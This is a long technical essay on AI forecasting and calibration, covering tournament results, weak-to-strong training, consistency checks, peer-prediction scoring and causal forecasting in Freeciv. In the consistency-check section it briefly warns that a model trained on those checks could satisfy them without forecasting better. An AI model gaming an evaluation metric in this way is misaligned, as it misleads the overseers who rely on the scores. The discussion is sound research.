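On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and bots had forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, which beat entries from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

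The result shows that a bot can beat a large field over four months on questions that nobody could look up. It doesn't show that AI forecasts better than the best people. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and the Cup does not test forecasts over several years. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. (Preseen had come third in the previous Cup.)

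A rank also depends on who takes part and how often. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The Cup gives more points to forecasters who are close to the truth for longer, so a bot that updates reliably has an advantage over people who update less consistently.

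Luck and boldness matter most at the top of a large field. Suppose that ten unrelated events each have a 90% chance, and every entrant says 90% except one, who says 99%. That entrant's expected Brier score is worse (0.098 against 0.090), but there is a 35% chance that all ten events happen, in which case the entrant comes first. A contest that rewards only the winner can therefore favour an overconfident forecaster, even if it uses a proper score. The Cup divides its human prize money in proportion to points, which weakens the incentive, but the publicity still goes to first place. Repeated success is better evidence of skill than one win, and Liang's bot was also leading a separate tournament for AIs when the Cup ended.

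### The missing calibration curves

None of these comparisons includes a reliability diagram or an ECE for Cassi or the Cup's winner, and published calibration curves for the leading systems are hard to find. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Prophet Arena measures calibration, while ForecastBench only partly does.

The limited evidence suggests that bots have had calibration errors worth correcting. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in two earlier seasons. That is about three times the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions. Telling the Future reports that current agents are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Neither finding shows how large the calibration error of any particular leading system is today.

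ForecastBench publishes its participants' forecasts, so anyone could draw a calibration curve for a system with hundreds of resolved questions. The same diagram should include a curve for the market price, since a system that copied the market would have a curve that followed it. Half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves fewer cases for checking the middle of the scale. For the superforecasters, a curve from market questions alone would be too imprecise to show much. Even if their 57 questions were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about six, and the observed frequency near 50% would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

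## Learning calibration from a weaker supervisor

Training on labels works best when the labels are more reliable than the model. As models surpass the people or older models that label their training data, it becomes hard to tell whether a disagreement with a label is the model's error or the supervisor's.

Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its supervisor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 66% of questions, because both are right on 63% and both are wrong on 3%. When they disagree, the model is right in 27 of every 34 cases. Someone who took the supervisor's labels for the truth would count every disagreement as the model's mistake, and would conclude that the model is right 66% of the time and overconfident by 24 points. Training it with RLCR on these labels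 would teach it to state 66%, which is the chance that the supervisor agrees with it.

### Weak-to-strong training

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an experimental version of this problem in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. This weak model, the teacher, learns a task from true answers and then labels new questions. A stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. Because the researchers have the true answers, they can check whether the student outperforms its teacher. It often does, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. But *Trust Functions* (2026), which reviews the work since then, notes that such students still trail models trained on true labels.

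A student can beat its teacher for the same reason that a model can beat the experts it imitates: it cannot reproduce errors that look random to it. Charikar and colleagues (2024) made this precise for squared error. Let w be the teacher's estimate for a case, s the student's and t the truth. Then

average of (s − t)² ≤ average of (w − t)² − average of (s − w)²

so the student improves on the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. In the earlier example of the biased experts, the model's squared distance from the truth was smaller than the experts' by 0.0225, which is exactly the squared disagreement between them.

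The proof assumes that the truth is among the functions the student can learn, and that any weighted average of two such functions is also among them. Without such assumptions, a student's disagreement with its teacher could just as well be a new mistake. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) replaces both assumptions with the condition that the student comes close to the average of the teachers it might have had. The paper proves that a large enough student meets this condition for one kind of regression. Its theory also favours students that make more confident predictions, which is a drawback for calibration because post-trained models are often already overconfident.

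The student learns the teacher's systematic errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows this for linear regression. The student can filter out much of the teacher's noise, but if the teacher cannot represent a feature, the student learns to ignore it too, even though it could have used it. Confident errors are especially harmful. *Trust Functions* cites evidence that when the questions differ from those the teacher learned on, confidently wrong labels can cause the student's training to fail.

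*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied ordinary distillation, in which a student model learns from the probabilities of another, usually more capable, model. The teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did. This is plausible because a teacher that gives 99% to an answer it should give 70% trains the student toward the wrong probability.

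### How much calibration the student inherits

Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed a limit on how far a student's calibration can drift from its teacher's. Let d be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and let C be a model's calibration error added up over all the possible answers. The theorem is

|C(student) − C(teacher)| ≤ 2√(1 − e^−d)

With two possible answers, C counts the same error twice, so the ECEs would differ by at most √(1 − e^−d), which is 0.10 for d = 0.01 and 0.31 for d = 0.1. If the teacher gives 70%, the divergence is about 0.01 when the student gives 76% and about 0.1 when the student gives 87%.

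However, the theorem is false as a statement about ECE. In the earlier example, forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% had an ECE of 0.499 when a bin boundary separated them. If a student makes those forecasts and its teacher gives 50% to every case, the teacher's ECE is 0. The divergence between student and teacher is about 0.000002, so the theorem would allow their ECEs to differ by only 0.0014. The proof wrongly substitutes the true probability of each case for the observed frequency among all cases with the same forecast. A corrected proof couldn't establish the claim either, because arbitrarily small changes to forecasts can cause large changes in ECE, as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) points out.

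The bound does hold for the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu present this distance as a possible standard for judging other measures of calibration error. In the example, the student's distance is at most 0.001, since changing all its forecasts to 50% would make them calibrated.

First, if a teacher's forecasts are on average 3 points from some calibrated set of forecasts, and the student's are on average 7 points from the teacher's, then the student's are on average at most 10 points from that calibrated set. Second, the divergence d limits the average gap between the student's and teacher's forecasts. When there are two possible answers, the gap is at most √(1 − e^−d), and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives the tighter limit √(d/2) when d is small. The student's distance to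 calibration is therefore within 7 points of the teacher's for d = 0.01, and within 22 points for d = 0.1.

A student that imitates its teacher closely will therefore have similar calibration, good or bad. But a student has to depart from its teacher to become more accurate, and every departure loosens the bound. In the example of the biased experts, the model's estimates differ from the experts' by about 15 points, so the bound would allow their distances to calibration to differ by about 15 points too. That is of little practical use, because many of the calibration errors in question are smaller.

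Yao and colleagues also ran experiments with small language models, using Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Base as teachers. After training on true labels, Pythia-70M had an ECE of 0.049 and an accuracy of 92.5%, and GPT-2-Base had an ECE of 0.042 and an accuracy of 91.0%. Pythia-70M taught three larger Pythia models, with up to 1 billion parameters, and GPT-2-Base taught the three larger versions of GPT-2. Pythia-70M was the least accurate model in its series but the best calibrated.

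As the students trained for longer on the teachers' labels, their accuracy and their ECE both fell towards the teachers' values. Longer training therefore improved calibration but reduced the accuracy advantage over the teachers that the training was meant to produce. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its series, ended up less accurate than its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image-recognition networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the gain.

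The experiments are consistent with a student inheriting its teacher's calibration. But both teachers were well calibrated, so the experiments don't show what a student would learn from a badly calibrated teacher, which is the more worrying case.

### Contradictions between two models

Weak-to-strong training makes the student copy the teacher's answers along with its calibration. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to transfer only the calibration. Its method leaves both models unchanged and uses contradictions between their probabilities to correct those of the stronger model. It needs a calibrated weaker model as a reference, but no correct answers.

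In their example, two models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The strong model assigns a 10% chance to half of the investments (group A) and a 70% chance to the other half (group B), which implies that 40% will double overall. The reference model assigns a 50% chance to every investment. The two models can't both be calibrated, whatever happens to the investments.

A trader could profit from this contradiction. Imagine a ticket for each investment that pays $1 if the investment doubles, and two people who trade at the prices the models imply. In group A, the trader buys a ticket for 10 cents from the person who follows the strong model and sells it for 50 cents to the person who follows the reference. In group B, the trader buys at 70 cents and sells at 50. The trader has passed every ticket on, so the outcomes don't matter. The profit is 40 cents in one half of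 the cases and the loss is 20 cents in the other, which leaves an average profit of 10 cents. (Each person would need a tiny extra payment to prefer the trade to doing nothing. The trader also has to trade in both groups, because the reference claims to be right only on average over all the investments.)

Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Forecasts of 20% and 80% from the strong model would pass this test, since the trader's gain of 30 cents in group A would cancel the loss of 30 cents in group B. Equal averages are not always enough, however. If the reference gives 40% to group A and 60% to group B while the strong model gives 90% and 10%, both average 50%, but no outcome rate in either group could match both forecasts.

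Economists have studied the same condition. Kong and colleagues link it to the no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey (1982). Under this theorem, people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned cannot profit by betting against each other.

### Projecting the forecasts

The correction moves the strong model's forecasts by the smallest amount that removes the contradiction. For yes-or-no events it works as follows. The developer puts many unlabelled questions to both models and records the share n_ij of questions for which the reference gives r_i and the strong model gives s_j. Let t_ij be the unknown frequency of "yes" among those questions. If the reference is calibrated, these frequencies must satisfy

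Σ_j n_ij t_ij = r_i Σ_j n_ij for every reference forecast r_i

Each set of frequencies that meets this condition implies a corrected value for the strong model's forecast s_j:

h_j = Σ_i n_ij t_ij / Σ_i n_ij

The method picks the set whose corrected values are closest to the original forecasts in average squared distance. This is called a projection. For other proper scores, the matching divergence replaces the squared distance. Once the developer has the map from s_j to h_j, they no longer need the reference.

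In the investment example, the two corrected forecasts must average 50%. The closest such pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%, because it raises both forecasts equally. If half of the investments do double, the strong model's Brier score improves by 0.01, however the doublings are divided between the groups. For example, if 20% of group A and 80% of group B double, the squared error falls by 0.01 in each group. If 50% of each group doubles, it falls by 0.07 in group A and rises by 0.05 in group B, an average fall of 0.01.

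The general guarantee follows from a geometric argument. If the reference is calibrated, one of the sets of frequencies that meet the condition is the true one, though nobody knows which. These sets form a convex region, and moving from outside a convex region to its nearest point reduces the squared distance to every point inside it by at least the square of the distance moved. Kong and colleagues prove that an improvement can be guaranteed if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. If they are mutually calibrated, the strong model might already be right, so any change could make it worse.

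The guarantee covers the proper score but not the ECE. If half of each group doubles, the correction leaves the strong model's ECE at 0.30. The correction also can't show that the strong model's distinction between the groups was worthless, because the reference has no information about the groups.

### Base models as references

The most convenient reference for a post-trained model is the base model it came from, since base models tend to be well calibrated. Kong and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer tokens. They fitted their correction using RLCR's reward, which combines accuracy and squared confidence error. The table compares this correction with two forms of temperature scaling, one that uses correct answers and one, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), that does not.

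| Model and test | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, projection | ECE, DACA | ECE, scaling with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
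| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

The projection lowered ECE by 47% to 87% in these six tests and left accuracy almost unchanged. In three of the tests, it also had a lower ECE than scaling with correct answers. The post-trained models were usually more accurate than their base versions, which is the case the method is designed for. For instance, Qwen3 got 82.5% of the MMLU-Redux questions right and its base version got 77.2%. On CommonsenseQA, though, the Qwen3 base model was slightly more accurate as well as better calibrated, so there was little reason to keep the post-trained model's answers.

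The results for Llama were weaker. On MMLU-Redux, its Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.212, but a constant confidence equal to its accuracy of 70.9% would have scored 0.206. Llama's base model had the lowest ECE of all six references, so a well-calibrated reference does not ensure a good correction. Kong and colleagues explain that this base model gave low confidence to unusually many answers, which made it less informative. They also shuffled the answer options and tried a reference that gave each option the same probability, and so carried no information. It reduced ECE much less than the base models did.

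DACA, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to the base model's, using only questions on which both choose the same answer. When their answers differ, the base model may assign a low probability to the post-trained model's answer only because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and matching that probability would make the post-trained model underconfident. However, questions on which the models agree are probably easier than the rest, so the hard-easy effect can make a temperature fitted on them too low for the others.

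BaseCal (Hexiang Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to score the post-trained model's answers. A second version avoids this extra query by converting the post-trained model's activations into a form that the base model's output layer can use, but it requires access to those activations. Kong and colleagues note that neither DACA nor BaseCal has a guarantee like theirs. In the six tests, however, DACA had a clearly lower ECE than the projection for Llama and about the same ECE for Qwen3 on CommonsenseQA, so the projection is not always the better choice despite its guarantee.

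The projection is also harder to apply beyond multiple choice because the computation grows with the number of different reports the models can give. Kong and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible for open-ended answers. They round confidences to the nearest percentage point and do not adjust any report that was absent from the fitting data.

### When the reference is biased

Return to the investments, and suppose that a share r of them doubles instead of the 50% that the reference predicts. Moving the forecasts from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80% then improves the Brier score by

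0.2r − 0.09

| Share that doubles | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.010 |
| 47% | −0.004 |
| 45% | 0 |
| 40% | +0.010 |
| 30% | +0.030 |

The correction helps only if the true share is above 45%, the midpoint between the two models' averages. In this simple case, the correction helps as long as the reference's bias is less than half the size of the contradiction, so large contradictions are safer to correct than small ones.

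Kong and colleagues prove a general version, in which the guaranteed improvement shrinks with the square root of the reference's calibration error. This guarantee is very conservative. For the investments, it applies only if the reference is within a quarter of a percentage point of the true share, although the actual limit is five points. Their experiments suggest that a reference can be much less well calibrated than the theory requires and still help. Ministral's base model had an ECE of 0.135 on CommonsenseQA, but using it as the reference still reduced the post-trained model's ECE to 0.057. However, no theorem explains why that reference worked, and another with the same ECE might not.

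### How one would know that the reference is calibrated

The calculation shows that the two models contradict each other, but trusting the reference is a separate assumption. If we assumed instead that the strong model was calibrated, the same calculation would lower the reference's 50% to 40%, and the expected improvement would again be 0.01.

Kong and colleagues recommend the method only where prior knowledge or a small set of labelled questions supports the choice of reference. For the investments, distinguishing a true share of 50% from the harmful 45% at two standard errors takes about 400 known outcomes. With that many outcomes, the developer could fit an ordinary recalibration map to the strong model without the reference. The reference is most useful when there are no answers to check it against, but the developer then has to assume that it remains calibrated.

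That assumption is doubtful for base models on questions beyond human knowledge, because they learn what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose most experts believe a false conjecture. The base model and the post-trained model may both give it a probability of 90% because that is how people write about it. Their estimates agree, so the projection changes nothing. A method that relies only on disagreement cannot detect an error that both models learned from the same text, or a bias that all human experts share.

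A reference from a different source would be less likely to share the strong model's errors. Kong and colleagues mention simple rule-based systems and statistical models as candidates. For event forecasts, a developer could use historical frequencies and test them on events whose outcomes became known only after the reference was fixed. Good results would support using the reference for new events of the same kind, but would be little evidence of its accuracy on events with no precedent.

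Only the shuffled reference is certain to be calibrated however hard the question is. If a question has four options in random order and exactly one is right, each position holds the right answer 25% of the time, even if nobody knows which option is right. But comparing a model with this reference can reveal only whether the model prefers certain positions. A model that assigns 100% probability to its chosen option, and chooses each position equally often, is mutually calibrated with the reference even if most of the model's answers are wrong.

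## Checking probabilities when no answer is available

A calibrated reference can correct another model's probabilities, but for an open mathematical conjecture or an event in 2060, nobody can check whether the reference is calibrated. A supervisor can still check a model's answers against one another. If a model gives a 60% chance that a treaty will last until 2060 and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong, and the supervisor can see this without knowing anything about the treaty.

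### Contradictions between a model's own answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of test for models that outperform the people who supervise them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended it to ten checks. The tester puts related questions to the model separately and compares the answers. Four of the checks are:

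| Check | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% for A, 50% for not A |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 70% for A, 60% for B, 65% for both |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B given A, 30% for both |
| Monotonicity over time | P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2035) | 30% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |

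Anyone who trades at inconsistent prices can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose the model buys tickets at prices equal to its probabilities. A trader sells it one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the treaty lasts, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 in either case, so the model loses 10 cents.

Fluri and colleagues measure a negation violation by this gain, |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|. On that measure, forecasts of 89% and 1% are as inconsistent as 60% and 50%, because both pairs miss 100% by ten points. But 1% for "not A" implies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A, while 89% implies odds of only 8 to 1. Paleka and colleagues therefore calculate the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that starts from the model's probabilities and moves its prices as the trader trades. For forecasts a and b of an event and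 its negation, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This gives V = 0.010 for 60% and 50%, and V = 0.057 for 89% and 1%. A check fails if V is at least 0.01. The second measure compares the inconsistency with the random variation expected from a forecaster that simulates the world a fixed number of times and counts how often each event happens.

A violation also puts a lower limit on the error. Changing the treaty forecasts from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% lowers their average Brier score by 0.0025, whether or not the treaty lasts. This guarantee works like the one for contradictions between two models. But the improvement is small, and the consistent forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities.

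### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Chess programs already play better than any human, but the rules of the game make some of their errors easy to detect. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Doing so changed the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced failures across the study's checks by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. So a supervisor who can't judge a single move can still prove that some evaluations are wrong, but finding a strong model's errors may take a deliberate search.

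Language models were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 questions about future events and counted violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probability | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the monotonicity check, the models predicted quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, in five different years between 2025 and 2040. Inconsistency was measured as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the years and the forecasts, with its sign reversed for quantities that can only fall. The conditional check tested whether the models' probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, and the newer model did hardly better on it than the older one.

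Paleka and colleagues then examined whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy. They tested eight language models from 2024 or earlier, with several prompts, and compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on resolved questions. The correlations below use the trading measure. A positive value means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Predictor of the Brier score | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news reports |
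|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Consequence (if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B)) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did better than the general test on both sets of questions, so it seems to measure more than overall ability. But several forecasters shared the same underlying model, so there are few independent cases, and the best of ten checks will rank first partly by luck. The negation check's correlation even had the wrong sign on news questions. These correlations compare forecasters with one another, so a supervisor can't use them to work out how far a particular probability is from the truth.

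A perfectly coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of war is 10% a year, but a model estimates it at 2%. The model gives 2% for one year, 10% for five years and 18% for ten, while the true figures are 10%, 41% and 65%. Its forecasts still pass every check in the table, because they rise with time and agree with its conditional probabilities.

### Removing the contradiction but not the error

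A model that computes P(not A) as 1 − P(A) always passes the negation check, even if its estimate of P(A) is poor. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar by telling GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes' rule didn't change significantly.

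Paleka and colleagues built a system that puts related questions to GPT-4o mini and replaces its answers with the consistent set that the trader's best strategy implies. The system became more consistent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably improve on the others or forecast more accurately. These experiments changed prompts and answers, not the model's weights. Training directly on the checks would more strongly reward shortcuts, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting better. For example, a constant forecast of 50% satisfies the negation, paraphrase and conjunction checks, although it fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose new checks that it expects the model to fail.

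They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which developers can use long before the outcomes are known. The checks are a sound way to find faults in forecasts on these questions, but passing them is weak evidence that the forecasts are calibrated.

### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

Another approach is to score a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Such methods, known as peer prediction, are designed to make honest research the best way to predict what others will say.

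Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, find 100 million in a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Suppose each receives $100 if all three numbers match and nothing otherwise. If the other two say zero, the third earns $100 by saying zero and nothing by saying 500 million. Whichever of the three numbers they agree on, none of them gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too.

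The prize does not depend on whether 500 million is right. If all three base their models on the same faulty records and the true number is 50 million, they still receive the full prize. A forecaster who noticed the fault would lose money by correcting for it.

The evidence on people is encouraging. In a randomised experiment on questions that did resolve, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters rewarded for predicting one another were about as accurate as those rewarded with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, panels of superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The panels ranked the policies similarly, and Karger and colleagues judge that the ranking has held up well. The similarity alone is weak support, though, because the panels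 were rewarded for agreeing.

The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who use the same search engine may all miss it.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address this problem by comparing each forecaster with someone who has more information. Forecasters report in turn, the market can close at random after any report, and the final forecast determines the payment of all but a few of them. If you report p and the reference forecast is r, your score is

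r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

The score is linear in r, the later forecaster's estimate, so your best report is the average value you expect for r. Suppose you believe an event has a 60% chance, and the later forecaster will see your evidence and one more clue, which will move the estimate to 90% or 30% with equal probability. The average is 60%, so your best report is your actual belief. But if you expect the later forecaster to be ten points too low in both cases, the average falls to 50%, and you will score higher on average by reporting 50% than 60%.

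Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, for long-range questions. Shared errors are a serious concern on these questions. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in 2022, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for the part of the error they had in common. The problem is harder with language models because copies of one model are not independent forecasters, and different models learn from much of the same text. They would score well for agreeing even where that text is wrong.

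### A test on open conjectures

A developer can also calibrate a model on questions that resolve and rely on it for those that don't. This assumes that calibration carries over, but the experiments with RLCR showed that it carries over only in part, even from one kind of resolvable question to others. Chandak and colleagues report that training on resolved news questions made OpenForecaster's long-range forecasts much more consistent, as measured by the checks of Paleka and colleagues. This is encouraging, but more coherent forecasts are not necessarily better calibrated.

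A more direct test comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success on 12 August 2026. It then worked on them until 1 September, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that somebody had already settled and five with faulty wording. For the remaining 87, the model's average probability was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%:

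| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.51. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50% or the 0.093 for a constant forecast of 10%. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof.

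The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled six of the 26 conjectures it put at 70% or higher, compared with three of the other 61, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start at the top of the list. But with only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10 even if the conjectures are independent. Some are not, since one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three.

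The selection of conjectures limits what the result shows about the model. Keeping only conjectures the model rated at 50% or more would not make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because calibration has to hold at every stated probability. But the study can't show how the model behaves below 50%, where most open problems probably belong. Asking for 100 problems above a threshold may also have led the model to inflate its estimates to fill the list. Nearly half of the conjectures that remained had estimates between 50% and 59%.

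The probabilities also lack a precise meaning because no fixed amount of computing time was set for each problem. The model selected problems it expected to settle in one or two focused sessions, but the work went on for almost three weeks. More computing time might have settled more problems, but it would have taken about 45 more successes to match the 54 that the stated probabilities implied.

The study covers one model and one branch of mathematics. A few of the formal proofs assume geometric facts because the proof checker's library does not yet contain them. Most importantly, Khaitan and colleagues tested whether the model could predict its own success, which they could verify when it produced a proof or counterexample. They did not test its estimates of the probability that a conjecture is true. Seventy-five of the original 100 conjectures remain open, so nobody can yet score such estimates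 for them.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Some questions about the future would have no complete answer even if we waited. A government that is considering a mask mandate wants to know how many people would die with it and without it, but it will observe only one of the two. A forecaster can instead give conditional probabilities, which can be scored when the condition comes true. Karger and colleagues warn that the difference between two conditional forecasts is not the effect of the policy. A mandate may be more likely when an epidemic is severe, as in this invented example:

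| | Probability | Chance of a mandate | Many deaths, with mandate | Many deaths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 50% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Mild wave | 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The mandate reduces the risk in both kinds of wave. But most mandates occur in severe waves, so the chance of many deaths given a mandate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. Without one it is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. A perfectly calibrated conditional forecaster would give these numbers, which make the mandate look harmful. The risk would be 35% if the government always imposed a mandate and 50% if it never did.

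Karger and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This removes the ambiguity, but no outcome can settle the question, so they combine it with reciprocal scoring.

Some AI systems may now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but the evidence on conditional ones is less favourable. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the post and found them significantly worse on conditional questions. Researchers at the institute told the blog's author that the systems had probably improved since but were still worse than the best superforecasters. They suggested approximating a causal forecast by conditioning on many background variables, such as the state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is too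 many for people but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

### Worlds that can be replayed

A researcher can return a computer simulation to an earlier moment, change one thing and compare what happens with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen up to 210 turns later. The researchers can also change a saved game, for example by adding 500 gold to a treasury, and score forecasts for the changed world.

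Lee and colleagues propose running the game many times from the same starting point and scoring forecasts against how often each event happens. Researchers could then estimate the true probability of a single case, which they can't do with ordinary data, as precisely as the available computing power allows. If an event happens in 30 of 100 runs, its estimated probability is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Researchers could then distinguish a forecast of 20% from one of 30% using a single starting point, which took several hundred questions when each had only one outcome.

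Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested how well 11 models predict the effects of changes to Freeciv games. Their data cover 475 worlds and 11 kinds of change, such as altering a treasury or a ruler's personality. For each change, they compared a run of the changed game with a run of the unchanged one. If d is the actual effect and d̂ is the predicted effect, the score is

1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

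A perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all 11 scored below zero on predicting their size in the main setting. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of predictions with the right direction were more than twice the actual effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which should have had almost no effect, as after real ones. Random differences between runs limit the best possible score to about 0.39, but they can't explain negative scores, since a model can score zero by predicting no effect.

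Knowing how the game works made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 when given tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Skill at ordinary forecasts was a poor predictor of skill at causal ones. GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities in unchanged games but worse than several other models at predicting the direction of effects. A developer therefore has to test causal forecasts separately.

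Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its opponents follow fixed rules. Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores correlated strongly with their results on real forecasting leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95), but each comparison included only four to six models. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models and found a rank correlation of 0.43 between Brier scores in their simulation and on ForecastBench's data questions. These correlations support using simulations to compare models, but they don't show that a model calibrated in Freeciv will be calibrated elsewhere.

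### Forecasts over longer horizons

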